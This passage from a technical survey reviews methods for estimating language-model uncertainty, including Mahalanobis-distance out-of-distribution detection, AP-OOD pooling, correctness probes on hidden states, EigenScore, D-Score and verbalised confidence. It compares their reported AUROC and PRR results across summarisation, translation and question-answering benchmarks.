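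The distance can also help locate the unfamiliar part of a document. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and recomputed the score. In a Newsroom article with embedded tweets, removing the tweets lowered the score, while removing sentences from the main text raised it.

Text length may account for some of the near-perfect results. An average over 20 tokens varies more than an average over 500, so a short dialogue can lie far from the mean whatever its topic. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found a length effect with a different feature-based score. Its AUROC for separating spam from ordinary text messages fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the messages compared were similar in length.

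### Predicting the quality of a summary

To test whether the scores also predict quality, Ren and colleagues had three people rate each of 400 summaries, 100 from each of four datasets, on a scale from 1 to 5. They computed Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between each score and the median rating. τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.256 means that the rankings agree on about 63% of pairs. A positive value in the table means that better summaries tended to get lower uncertainty scores, as they should.

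| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Output, relative distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Output, trained classifier | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Perplexity and relative distance, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

With only 100 summaries per dataset, a correlation below about 0.13 could easily be chance. The relative distance therefore did not clearly show which BBC summaries were good, although it distinguished BBC articles from the rest very well. Perplexity, by contrast, was useful on BBC articles, but its correlation with quality was close to zero on Reddit stories and dialogues.

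The distance did better on the mixed set partly because quality fell as the texts became less familiar. The average rating, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN/Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for SAMSum. The relative distance placed the other news sets between the BBC articles and the informal texts, so it could predict much of this decline. It also helped rank summaries within SAMSum.

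Perplexity and distance complement each other because perplexity is informative when the input resembles the training data, and distance indicates when it does not. Ren and colleagues combined them by converting each score to a percentile rank and adding the two. Suppose a summary of a CNN article is at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance, while a BBC summary is at the 70th and 10th. The totals are 110 and 80, so the CNN summary gets the higher uncertainty score even though its wording was more predictable. A linear regression on perplexity and both distances did slightly better on the mixed set, with a τ of 0.422, but it needed training examples of known quality.

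Ren and colleagues relate perplexity to aleatoric uncertainty and feature distance to epistemic uncertainty. This correspondence is approximate at best, since perplexity also rises with epistemic uncertainty.

The trained classifier shows that better detection does not guarantee better prediction of quality. It is a logistic regression that learns to separate the features of training texts from those of background texts. The relative distance has the same form if the two Gaussians share a covariance. The classifier detected CNN/Daily Mail articles better than the relative distance did, but its correlation with ratings across all four datasets was only 0.213. Its scores for near and far datasets overlapped, so they could not predict that CNN summaries would usually be better than dialogue summaries.

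### Good translations of unfamiliar text

Ren and colleagues also trained an English-to-French translation model on WMT15, a standard collection of sentence pairs. They measured quality with BLEURT, a learned metric that scores a translation from roughly 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human one. The table lists some of their test sets and the share of each set's distinct words that also appear in the training data.

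| Test set | Translation quality (BLEURT) | AUROC, input relative distance | Words shared with training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen WMT15 sentences | 0.674 | – | 45.4% |
| Law | 0.781 | 0.389 | 48.8% |
| News from 2014 | 0.731 | 0.798 | 39.0% |
| Medical | 0.643 | 0.840 | 33.5% |
| IT | 0.588 | 0.959 | 35.9% |
| Koran | 0.491 | 0.957 | 32.6% |

The distance failed to detect that the legal sentences came from a different source. Its AUROC was 0.389 for inputs and 0.355 for outputs, so legal text usually looked more familiar than unseen sentences from the training source. But the model translated the legal text better than any other set, so this failure would not have misled a user who wanted a warning about bad translations.

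Ren and colleagues attribute the failure partly to vocabulary. The legal set shared more words with the training data than even the unseen WMT15 sentences did. When the comparison included phrases of up to four words, only the WMT15 sentences overlapped more. The background distance probably contributed too. The plain input distance had an AUROC of 0.511, so legal sentences were about as far from the training data as the unseen WMT15 sentences. Subtracting the background distance lowered the AUROC below chance, which suggests that legal sentences are unusually far from ordinary web text. With a different web collection as the background, the AUROC fell further, to 0.269.

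Saghir shows another way a distance can perform worse than chance, though in classifying short texts rather than in translation. A group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. In one dimension, a familiar group with mean 0 and variance 1 has an average of 1. An unfamiliar group with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25 has an average of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so it looks more familiar even though its centre is farther away. On a set of hateful and ordinary tweets, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444, which rose to 0.545 when the two groups were artificially given equal spread. Legal sentences tend to be formulaic, so a similar effect is possible with them.

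Feature distance distinguished the 2014 news from familiar sentences fairly well, but the news translations had a higher BLEURT score than the translations of the familiar sentences. A system that rejected the news as unfamiliar would have discarded good translations.

Across all the translation sets, perplexity predicted quality better than the relative input distance did, with a τ with BLEURT of 0.286 compared with 0.195. Adding their ranks gave 0.361. Unlike in summarisation, perplexity kept a τ of at least 0.22 within every unfamiliar set. This may be because a source sentence limits its correct translations much more than an article limits its summary.

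### The objection to a single Gaussian

The method represents all familiar texts with one mean and one covariance. *Rainproof* argues that this suits text generation badly. Its plots of translation models' encoder features show several separate clusters, with the estimated mean between them. Classifiers can address this by using a separate mean for each class, but that option is not available in text generation.

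Distances from a single Gaussian can mislead when familiar features form separate clusters. Suppose the features lie around −3 and +3 in equal numbers, with a variance of 1 around each point. Their overall mean is 0 and their overall variance is 10. A feature at 0 is unlike nearly all the familiar ones, but its squared distance is 0, while a typical familiar feature at 3 has a squared distance of 9/10. Subtracting the distance to a wider background Gaussian with the same mean would still leave the feature at 0 with the lower score.

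How much this matters in practice is less clear. A nearest-neighbour distance compares a text with individual training texts, so it does not assume a single cluster. Ren and colleagues tested one on the summariser's outputs and got an AUROC of 0.860 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 0.958 for the relative distance. The nearest-neighbour distance also did worse on the other unfamiliar sets. Dropping the Gaussian did not by itself improve detection, and clusters may exist without unfamiliar texts falling between them.

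*Rainproof* also tested how rejecting inputs with a large Mahalanobis distance affects translation quality. It set the threshold to reject 20% of familiar sentences and measured quality with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a human translation.

When the unfamiliar sentences were in the wrong language, such as Catalan given to a Spanish-to-English model, the filter raised average BLEU from 50.1 to 55.3. The model handled such inputs badly. For example, it returned "Bon any nou!" (Happy New Year!) unchanged. When the unfamiliar sentences came from medical and parliamentary texts, the filter rejected 63% of them, but average BLEU fell from 46.2 to 45.4. The model had translated many of these sentences well. A filter based on the probability of the output detected these texts less well (AUROC 0.73 against 0.78), but it raised average BLEU to 50.9.

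### Learning how to pool the tokens

Averaging the tokens before measuring a distance can also hide useful differences. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give an example with two tokens per text and two components per token. Familiar texts have tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

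Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights. It starts by writing the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions wⱼ:

d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ · z̄ − wⱼ · μ)²

Here z̄ is the average of the text's token features and μ is the mean for familiar texts. AP-OOD then computes a separate average for each direction, giving token s with feature zₛ the weight

aⱼₛ = exp(β wⱼ · zₛ) / Σᵣ exp(β wⱼ · zᵣ)

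The method computes the reference value for each direction in the same way, from the tokens of all the familiar texts together. If β is 0, every token gets the same weight, and if there are also as many directions as components, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance. If β is positive, tokens that point along wⱼ get more weight.

In the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with w. Their weights are therefore 0.98 and 0.02, and their weighted average is 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have a dot product of 0, so their average is 0. The reference value is also 1.93, so the squared distance is 0 for the familiar text and about 3.7 for the unfamiliar text.

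Training adjusts the directions to reduce the distances of familiar texts. By itself, this would shrink every direction to zero, so the loss also subtracts the sum of log ‖wⱼ‖², which penalises short directions. Training does not change the language model. If background texts are available, a second version of the loss also increases their distances.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated most of the earlier experiments with the same summarisation model and a newly trained translation model. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the unfamiliar sets.

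| Method | Summarisation, input | Summarisation, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without training on background texts* | | | | |
| Perplexity | – | 0.638 | – | 0.723 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.748 | 0.774 |
| *With background texts* | | | | |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.933 | 0.975 | 0.792 | 0.791 |
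| AP-OOD | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.883 | 0.875 |

The gain was largest on CNN/Daily Mail articles, where learned pooling raised the AUROC for inputs from 0.690 to 0.975. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar articles, AP-OOD accepted an average of 4.7% of unfamiliar ones across the four summarisation sets, compared with 27.8% for the best competing method without background texts. This version of AP-OOD still used some background texts to choose β and the number of directions.

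Translation was much harder. Without background texts, AP-OOD's output score still accepted 70% of unfamiliar sentences at the same threshold, and its average AUROC was lower than that of the relative distance. Legal text remained difficult for every method. The relative distance had an AUROC of about 0.30 on it, which confirms the earlier failure, and AP-OOD had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.63.

The two studies disagree about perplexity in translation. Ren and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.343 on IT texts and 0.359 on film subtitles, while Hofmann and colleagues found 0.913 on both. Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity works better in translation than in summarisation because a sentence has fewer valid translations than an article has valid summaries. That could explain a difference between the tasks, but it doesn't explain why two studies of translation disagree. The translation model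 had about 2 million training steps in the earlier study and 100,000 in the later one, so perplexity's value as a detector may depend heavily on the particular model. Its failure on CNN/Daily Mail is better established, since the later study found an AUROC of 0.417 there.

Hofmann and colleagues tested only how well AP-OOD detects unfamiliar text, so its higher AUROCs do not show that it is better at predicting bad summaries or translations. They also tested it on Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model. Its AUROC averaged 0.867 across five unfamiliar sources, compared with 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance. They expect larger models to be harder to test, because developers often keep the training data secret and it covers so much that few texts are clearly unfamiliar.

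## Predicting wrong answers from hidden states

Distance from the training data is hard to measure for a general-purpose language model, because the data are usually secret and very varied. This distance would also miss many errors, because models do badly on some tasks that their training data cover. For example, a model may get a long multiplication wrong even after training on thousands of them.

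Some researchers therefore measure how far an answer's hidden states are from those of correct answers. Others train a probe on hidden states to separate right answers from wrong ones, or look for signs of uncertainty in the geometry of the hidden states. Methods that learn from labelled answers can fail on new kinds of question, so their performance on those matters more than their performance on the kind they learned from.

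### Distance from correct answers

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, adapted Mahalanobis distance to the hidden states of individual tokens. The method starts with prompts, the model's answers and a quality score for each answer. It keeps the answers that score above a threshold and saves the hidden state of every token in them at every layer. It then computes the mean and covariance matrix of these hidden states at each layer.

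For a new answer of T tokens, the program computes the squared Mahalanobis distance d²(t, l) of each token t at each layer l, then averages over the tokens:

D_l = (1/T) Σ d²(t, l), summed over the tokens

This gives one distance per layer, or 32 for Llama 3.1 8B. Neighbouring layers give similar distances, so the method reduces them to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most. A linear regression then predicts answer quality from those ten numbers. A variant uses relative distances.

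Vazhentsev and colleagues fit the means and covariances on one part of the labelled data and the regression on another. Without this split, the regression would learn from artificially small distances, because the same answers would have been used to fit the means and covariances. After fitting the regression, they re-estimate the means and covariances from all the data.

The method is better described as a small probe that uses distances as its inputs. Its final score is not an ordinary distance, because if right answers tend to lie farther from the mean at some layer, the regression can treat a large distance at that layer as a sign that the answer is right.

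Earlier methods for summarisation and translation averaged the tokens' hidden states and then measured one distance. Measuring a distance for each token and averaging the distances works much better. Suppose each hidden state has one component, with mean 0 and variance 1. One answer has two tokens at 0.5 and −0.5, and another has two at 3 and −3. The average hidden state is 0 for both answers, so the earlier methods give them the same distance. The average squared token distance is 0.25 for the first answer and 9 for the second, because it includes the spread of the tokens.

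In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, distances between averaged features had a PRR near or below zero on most datasets. They did better on GSM8K but still did not beat sequence probability. Restricting the reference set to good answers raised the PRR of the token-level distances by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

The regression can take sequence probability as an extra input. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested a hybrid called HUQ, which combines the regression's output score with sequence probability using settings tuned on labelled data. The table gives PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B, using relative distances. Answer quality is measured by accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU, and on the other datasets by AlignScore, a model's estimate of how well an answer agrees with a reference.

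| Dataset | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Distances | Distances and probability | HUQ hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (summaries) | −0.128 | 0.012 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.096 | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.007 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.506 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.450 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.466 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
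| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.669 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| GSM8K | 0.380 | 0.424 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.220 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |

The combination of distances and probability beat sequence probability on five of these eight sets and lost on three. The largest gain was on MMLU, where the PRR rose from 0.405 to 0.816. Neither input alone had a PRR above 0.51 there, so the two must contain different information about which answers are wrong. On TriviaQA the distances added almost nothing. On CNN/Daily Mail every score in the table did badly, and perplexity was the best, at 0.242.

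The trained methods had an advantage over sequence probability in this comparison because they learned from labelled answers from the same dataset. However, they do not need many labels. On most datasets, they did only slightly worse with 200 to 500 labelled answers than with 2,000 to 5,000.

The combined methods added only 5.3% to 7.6% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that sampled five more answers added 315% to 700%.

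### Probes trained on correctness

A probe can also use the hidden state directly. The simplest kind is a logistic regression, which learns a weight vector w and a constant b from labelled answers:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced the SAPLMA probe in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. They tried it on hidden states from five layers of two language models, from the middle layer to the last. Later papers use the name for various designs, including a logistic regression on the last token and a network that averages over all tokens, so two results for "SAPLMA" may come from different probes.

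One reason to use a probe is that a model's output can look confident when the answer is wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, rewrote the passages accompanying 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. They then selected the questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with the false one. An uncertainty score computed from the logits tended to be lower for the wrong answers than for the right ones. A retrieval system that supplies a false document could therefore cause errors that token probabilities do not reveal.

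In a separate test on ordinary questions, Zhou and colleagues compared probes with the average log-probability of the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.591 for log-probability. The gap was much smaller on TriviaQA, at 0.812 against 0.774 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.810 against 0.806 for Gemma 3 12B. The distance regression showed a similar pattern, with little gain on trivia.

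*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested how much hidden states add to a detector that already has the output-side signals, using Qwen and Llama models. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060. On a task that required naming identifiers that exist in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. Hidden states alone did well on that task, but so did a much simpler detector that used only the identifier the model had named. That detector reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, so a high score for a probe does not show that it found anything the output lacked.

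Some probes predict an error before the model writes anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests. Its AUROC over 444 tasks was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Developers could use such a probe to send hard tasks to a stronger model without first wasting computation on a failed attempt. But the probe estimates the model's chance of success on the task, so it can't distinguish a correct program from a faulty one written for the same prompt.

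### How complex a probe needs to be

Researchers disagree about whether a probe should be more complex than a logistic regression. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared paired examples in three models of about 7 billion parameters. The hidden states of hallucinated and correct text differed mainly by a shift in one direction, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complex designs.

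Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found the opposite in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Small neural networks beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC. However, their probes had an unusual task. They added the word "True" or "False" after the model's answer, and the probe had to predict whether that word was appropriate:

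| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

Suppose the hidden state has one component for correctness and another for the added word. Each label then occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the two labels. A linear probe would fail at this task even if correctness lay along a single direction. The neural network's advantage may therefore come from how the labels are arranged, and the result does not refute the finding of a mean shift.

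*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven question sets. Linear probes on hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat when the training and test questions came from the same set. More complex probes helped mainly with weak inputs and generally did worse on new datasets. About 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to train a useful probe.

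Probes worked better when a language model labeled the training answers as right or wrong than when the labels were based on word overlap with a reference answer, presumably because a correct answer can use different words from the reference. Asking the answering model for a one-sentence explanation tended to make its errors harder to detect, even when it did not reduce accuracy.

### The EigenScore

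The EigenScore uses hidden states without any labels. Chao Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as part of a method called INSIDE. It measures agreement between sampled answers, as semantic entropy does, but compares their hidden states instead of their meanings. The program samples K answers, takes one vector for each and computes the K × K covariance matrix of those vectors. With λₖ for its eigenvalues,

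EigenScore = (1/K) Σ log λₖ

A small constant added to the diagonal keeps the logarithms finite. Suppose two answers each have a variance of 1. If their vectors are uncorrelated, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is 0. If their correlation is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the score falls to −0.83. Similar answers therefore give a lower uncertainty score.

EigenScore requires extra computation to sample several answers, as well as access to hidden states. It still performed worse than sequence probability on both datasets in Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, where EigenScore's PRR was 0.619 on TriviaQA and 0.196 on MMLU.

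*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a single text. It puts the hidden states of the text's tokens into a matrix and computes the singular values, which measure how much the matrix varies in each of its main directions. The D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least 1/τ of the largest, for a chosen τ. With τ = 4 and singular values of 10, 6, 3 and 0.5, the score is 3. The hypothesis is that when a text conflicts with what the model has learned, the hidden states represent both the claim and the evidence against it, so they spread over more directions.

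Raimondi and colleagues found that the D-Score beat the methods they compared it with on two sets of annotated texts and three models. Text length may contribute to this result. A text's matrix has no more non-zero singular values than the text has tokens, so longer texts can have higher scores, and they also have more chances to include a false claim. Raimondi and colleagues expect the score to detect only errors that conflict with the model's own information, not errors that the model has no information to recognise. The same limit probably applies to any detector that relies on hidden states.

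### Out-of-distribution scores for reasoning errors

Choosing the next token is a form of classification in which each token in the vocabulary is a class. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies two scores from image classification to language models. Both use the final hidden state z and the weight vectors w that turn it into logits, and neither needs labels or extra samples.

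The first score, NCI, measures how closely z points towards the weight vector of the top token. The other, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before another token overtook it. Leaving out the constant terms, which are zero in many models,

NCI = w_top · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

fDBD = average over other tokens c of (w_top · z − w_c · z) / (‖w_top − w_c‖ · ‖z − μ‖)

Low values indicate uncertainty. The program averages them over all the tokens in the response.

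The vector μ should be the average feature of the training data, which is unavailable, so Liu and colleagues used the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. In a model without constant terms, that point is the origin. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, NCI had an AUROC of 0.661 for Llama 3.2 3B when μ was the origin and 0.628 when μ was the average feature of the test's own training questions.

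With μ at the origin, NCI is the top logit divided by the length of z. Suppose two tokens have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and z is (3, 1). The logits are 3 and 1, so the top token has a probability of 0.88, NCI is 0.95 and fDBD is 0.45. If z grows to (30, 10), the probability rises to almost exactly 1, but NCI and fDBD stay the same. Both scores correct for the length of the hidden state, which can make probabilities extreme without changing the ranking of the tokens.

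This also means that the scores have little to do with unfamiliar data, despite their origin. They use no reference set and measure how clearly the model prefers one token to the others, so they are closer to token probabilities than to Mahalanobis distance. The table gives their AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on CSQA and the mathematics sets GSM8K and AQuA.

| Model and score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
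|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fDBD | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3 32B, perplexity | 0.584 | 0.769 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3 32B, NCI | 0.645 | 0.758 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3 32B, fDBD | 0.657 | 0.806 | 0.654 |

The scores added only 2% to 3% to generation time. Semantic entropy used just three samples, and it suits short answers better than chains of reasoning, which can differ in many valid ways. Liu and colleagues did not compare their scores with trained probes. They acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are so short that the average covers only a few tokens.

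### What happens when the questions change

Methods that learn from labelled answers have a harder task when their training data excludes the target dataset. Vazhentsev and colleagues left out the target dataset, trained each method on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested it on the target. In the table, the number before each arrow is the PRR when the method was trained on the target dataset, and the number after it is the PRR when it was not.

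| Test set | Sequence probability | SAPLMA | Distances and probability | HUQ hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 0.218 | 0.313 → 0.075 | 0.408 → 0.314 | 0.297 → 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.490 → 0.129 | 0.575 → 0.304 | 0.506 → 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.112 → 0.009 | 0.353 → 0.122 | 0.308 → 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.388 → 0.091 | 0.542 → 0.598 | 0.653 → 0.644 |
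| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.481 → −0.097 | 0.816 → 0.681 | 0.609 → 0.770 |

SAPLMA lost most of its value on every set, and on MMLU it became slightly worse than chance. The HUQ hybrid had the best average rank of the eight methods, at 1.71, with sequence probability second at 2.29. But on SAMSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, the hybrid's PRR was within about 0.01 of sequence probability's. Its lead came from SciQ and MMLU, and its PRR on MMLU was oddly higher without MMLU in the training data than with it.

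In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with larger changes. They trained more than 2,000 probes, keeping the amount of training data constant while making the data less and less like the test data. The table gives average PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions with short answers.

| Training data | Sequence probability (no training) | SAPLMA, middle layer | SAPLMA, top layer | HUQ hybrid, plain distances |
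|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.57 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.22 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The hybrid's success in the second row matches the earlier result, but that success did not hold under a larger change. Including sequence probability did not prevent this, probably because the rule for combining the two scores also came from unsuitable data. Of all the methods tested on Llama and Gemma, only this hybrid beat sequence probability on short answers from a new dataset, and only in that one setting.

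The choice of layer mattered much more on new questions than on familiar ones, where it made little difference. Averaging over the answer's tokens also transferred better than using a single token. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have had little reason to choose the more reliable design.

On long answers, every method performed close to chance on new datasets when AlignScore supplied the quality scores for training and testing. Sequence probability was no better, with a PRR of −0.01, so it is not a safe fallback in this case. The methods transferred substantially better when a language model judged the answers for both training and testing, which suggests that noisy quality scores caused part of the failure.

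Stacey and colleagues also found that a linear probe could still do well on each dataset when trained on it. The hidden states therefore contained information about correctness in every case, but the direction that indicated it differed between datasets. Training the probe on labels from the new dataset can fix this problem, even where adding more labels from the old one may not.

### Making probes transfer

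A probe may fail on new questions because it learned a shortcut. If a model's wrong trivia answers are longer than its right ones, a probe can do well by measuring length but will fail on a dataset where length is unrelated to correctness. Bhandari and colleagues designed their "True" and "False" labels to prevent this. Right and wrong answers each appear equally often with both labels, so no property of the question or answer alone can predict the label. They trained probes only on TriviaQA and compared them with ordinary probes that predict whether the answer is right. The table gives AUROCs.

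| Model and probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 2 2B, balanced labels | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, balanced labels | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, balanced labels | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

Probes trained on the balanced labels did better than the ordinary probes in five of the six tests on new datasets, although for Gemma and Llama they did slightly worse on TriviaQA itself. This pattern would be expected if the ordinary probes had learned shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, and the AUROCs remained low on PopQA, which asks about obscure people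 and things.

Srey and colleagues found that probes transferred better when their input was a compact summary, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, instead of hidden states. Hidden states lost much of their advantage on new datasets, especially when the type of task changed. Srey and colleagues then applied probes trained on short benchmark questions to claims in long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. Results varied, but the probes remained competitive with sampling methods and with probes trained on a few labels from the new setting. These probes seem a reasonable starting point when no suitable labels exist yet.

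Transfer also depends on the language model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on each of three datasets and tested it on the other two. For a small Llama model, the probe's accuracy exceeded the baseline of always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on its own dataset and by 15.2 points on the others. For small Gemma and Qwen models, average accuracy on new datasets was below that baseline, so a successful transfer test on one model is weak evidence that probes will transfer on another.

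### Larger models and unreliable benchmarks

Most of these transfer tests used models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested twelve models with up to 72 billion, but trained and tested each probe on the same dataset. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, SAPLMA and a new probe, DRIFT, had AUROCs of about 0.91, and the average across the twelve models was 0.879. Methods that used no labels performed close to chance. Trained probes therefore work on fairly large models given suitable labels, but these results do not show that they transfer better as models grow.

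Hussain and Kantarcioglu also found that some popular benchmarks make detectors look better than they are. Four of their six datasets put the correct answer in the prompt alongside a false one. On HaluEval, a score based only on the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model. A probe with a similar result on such data may have learned only how the false answers were phrased. Bhandari and colleagues avoided this problem by taking only the questions from HaluEval and having the models write their own answers.

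On RAGTruth, which contains answers based on supplied documents, all 22 methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance. But the test could easily have missed a weak signal, because it used only about 100 answers, roughly 31 of them hallucinated. With a sample that small, chance alone could move an AUROC by about 0.12 in either direction. The D-Score did well on RAGTruth, and *Grounding Probes* (2026) also reports successfully detecting hallucinations in it with linear probes.

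*Grounding Probes* took its hidden states from a second model that read the finished text, instead of from the model that wrote it. Probes can therefore be used with commercial models whose hidden states are private. The training and test labels both came from RAGTruth and followed the same annotation rules, so the probes may have learned those rules as well as whether the text was supported. Each probe works only with the model that supplied its hidden states, so replacing that model requires extracting the hidden states again and training a new probe.

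## Asking the model how confident it is

Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states when asked. It is available even when the provider withholds hidden states and token probabilities, and it adds only a few tokens to the answer. It refers to the answer's content, so it does not drop just because the answer can be phrased in many ways. However, the model generates "90%" the same way it generates any other text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that the number may depend on habits learned in training, on the prompt or on how fluent the preceding text was, and need not match any internal probability.

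### Ways of asking

The table shows four ways of asking, with shortened prompts and invented replies.

| Method | Prompt | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "What is the capital of Australia? Give your best guess and the chance, from 0 to 1, that it is right." | "Canberra, 0.95" |
| Number in a second turn | After the model has answered "Canberra": "How likely is that answer to be right? Reply with a number from 0 to 1." | "0.9" |
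| Several candidates | "What is the capital of Australia? Give three guesses and a probability for each." | "Canberra 0.85, Sydney 0.10, Melbourne 0.03" |
| Hedging words | "What is the capital of Australia?" A second model then rates how confident the reply sounds. | "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain", rated 0.7 |

Asking for confidence in a second turn resembles P(True), except that the score is the number the model writes, not the probability of the word "True". Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, also tried asking in a separate session, where the prompt presents the model's answer only as a possible answer. They reasoned that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

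Asking for several candidate answers makes the model consider alternatives, and considering alternatives reduces overconfidence in people. Wang and Zhang describe a stricter version that adds "none of the above" as an option and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. The model might then reply "Canberra 0.80, Sydney 0.10, Melbourne 0.05, none of the above 0.05".

A developer has to convert hedging words into numbers. One way is to use a second model. Another is to have the original model choose from a fixed list of phrases, such as "likely" or "almost certain". The developer then assigns each phrase a probability, based either on a survey of what people take the phrase to mean or on how often the model was right when it used that phrase on labelled questions.

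### The first experiments

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions and labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of a type right, they labelled every answer of that type 30%, including answers to easy questions.

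They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, stated confidence had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training questions. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than token probability (0.104). The trained model also seemed to use only percentages that had appeared in its training data.

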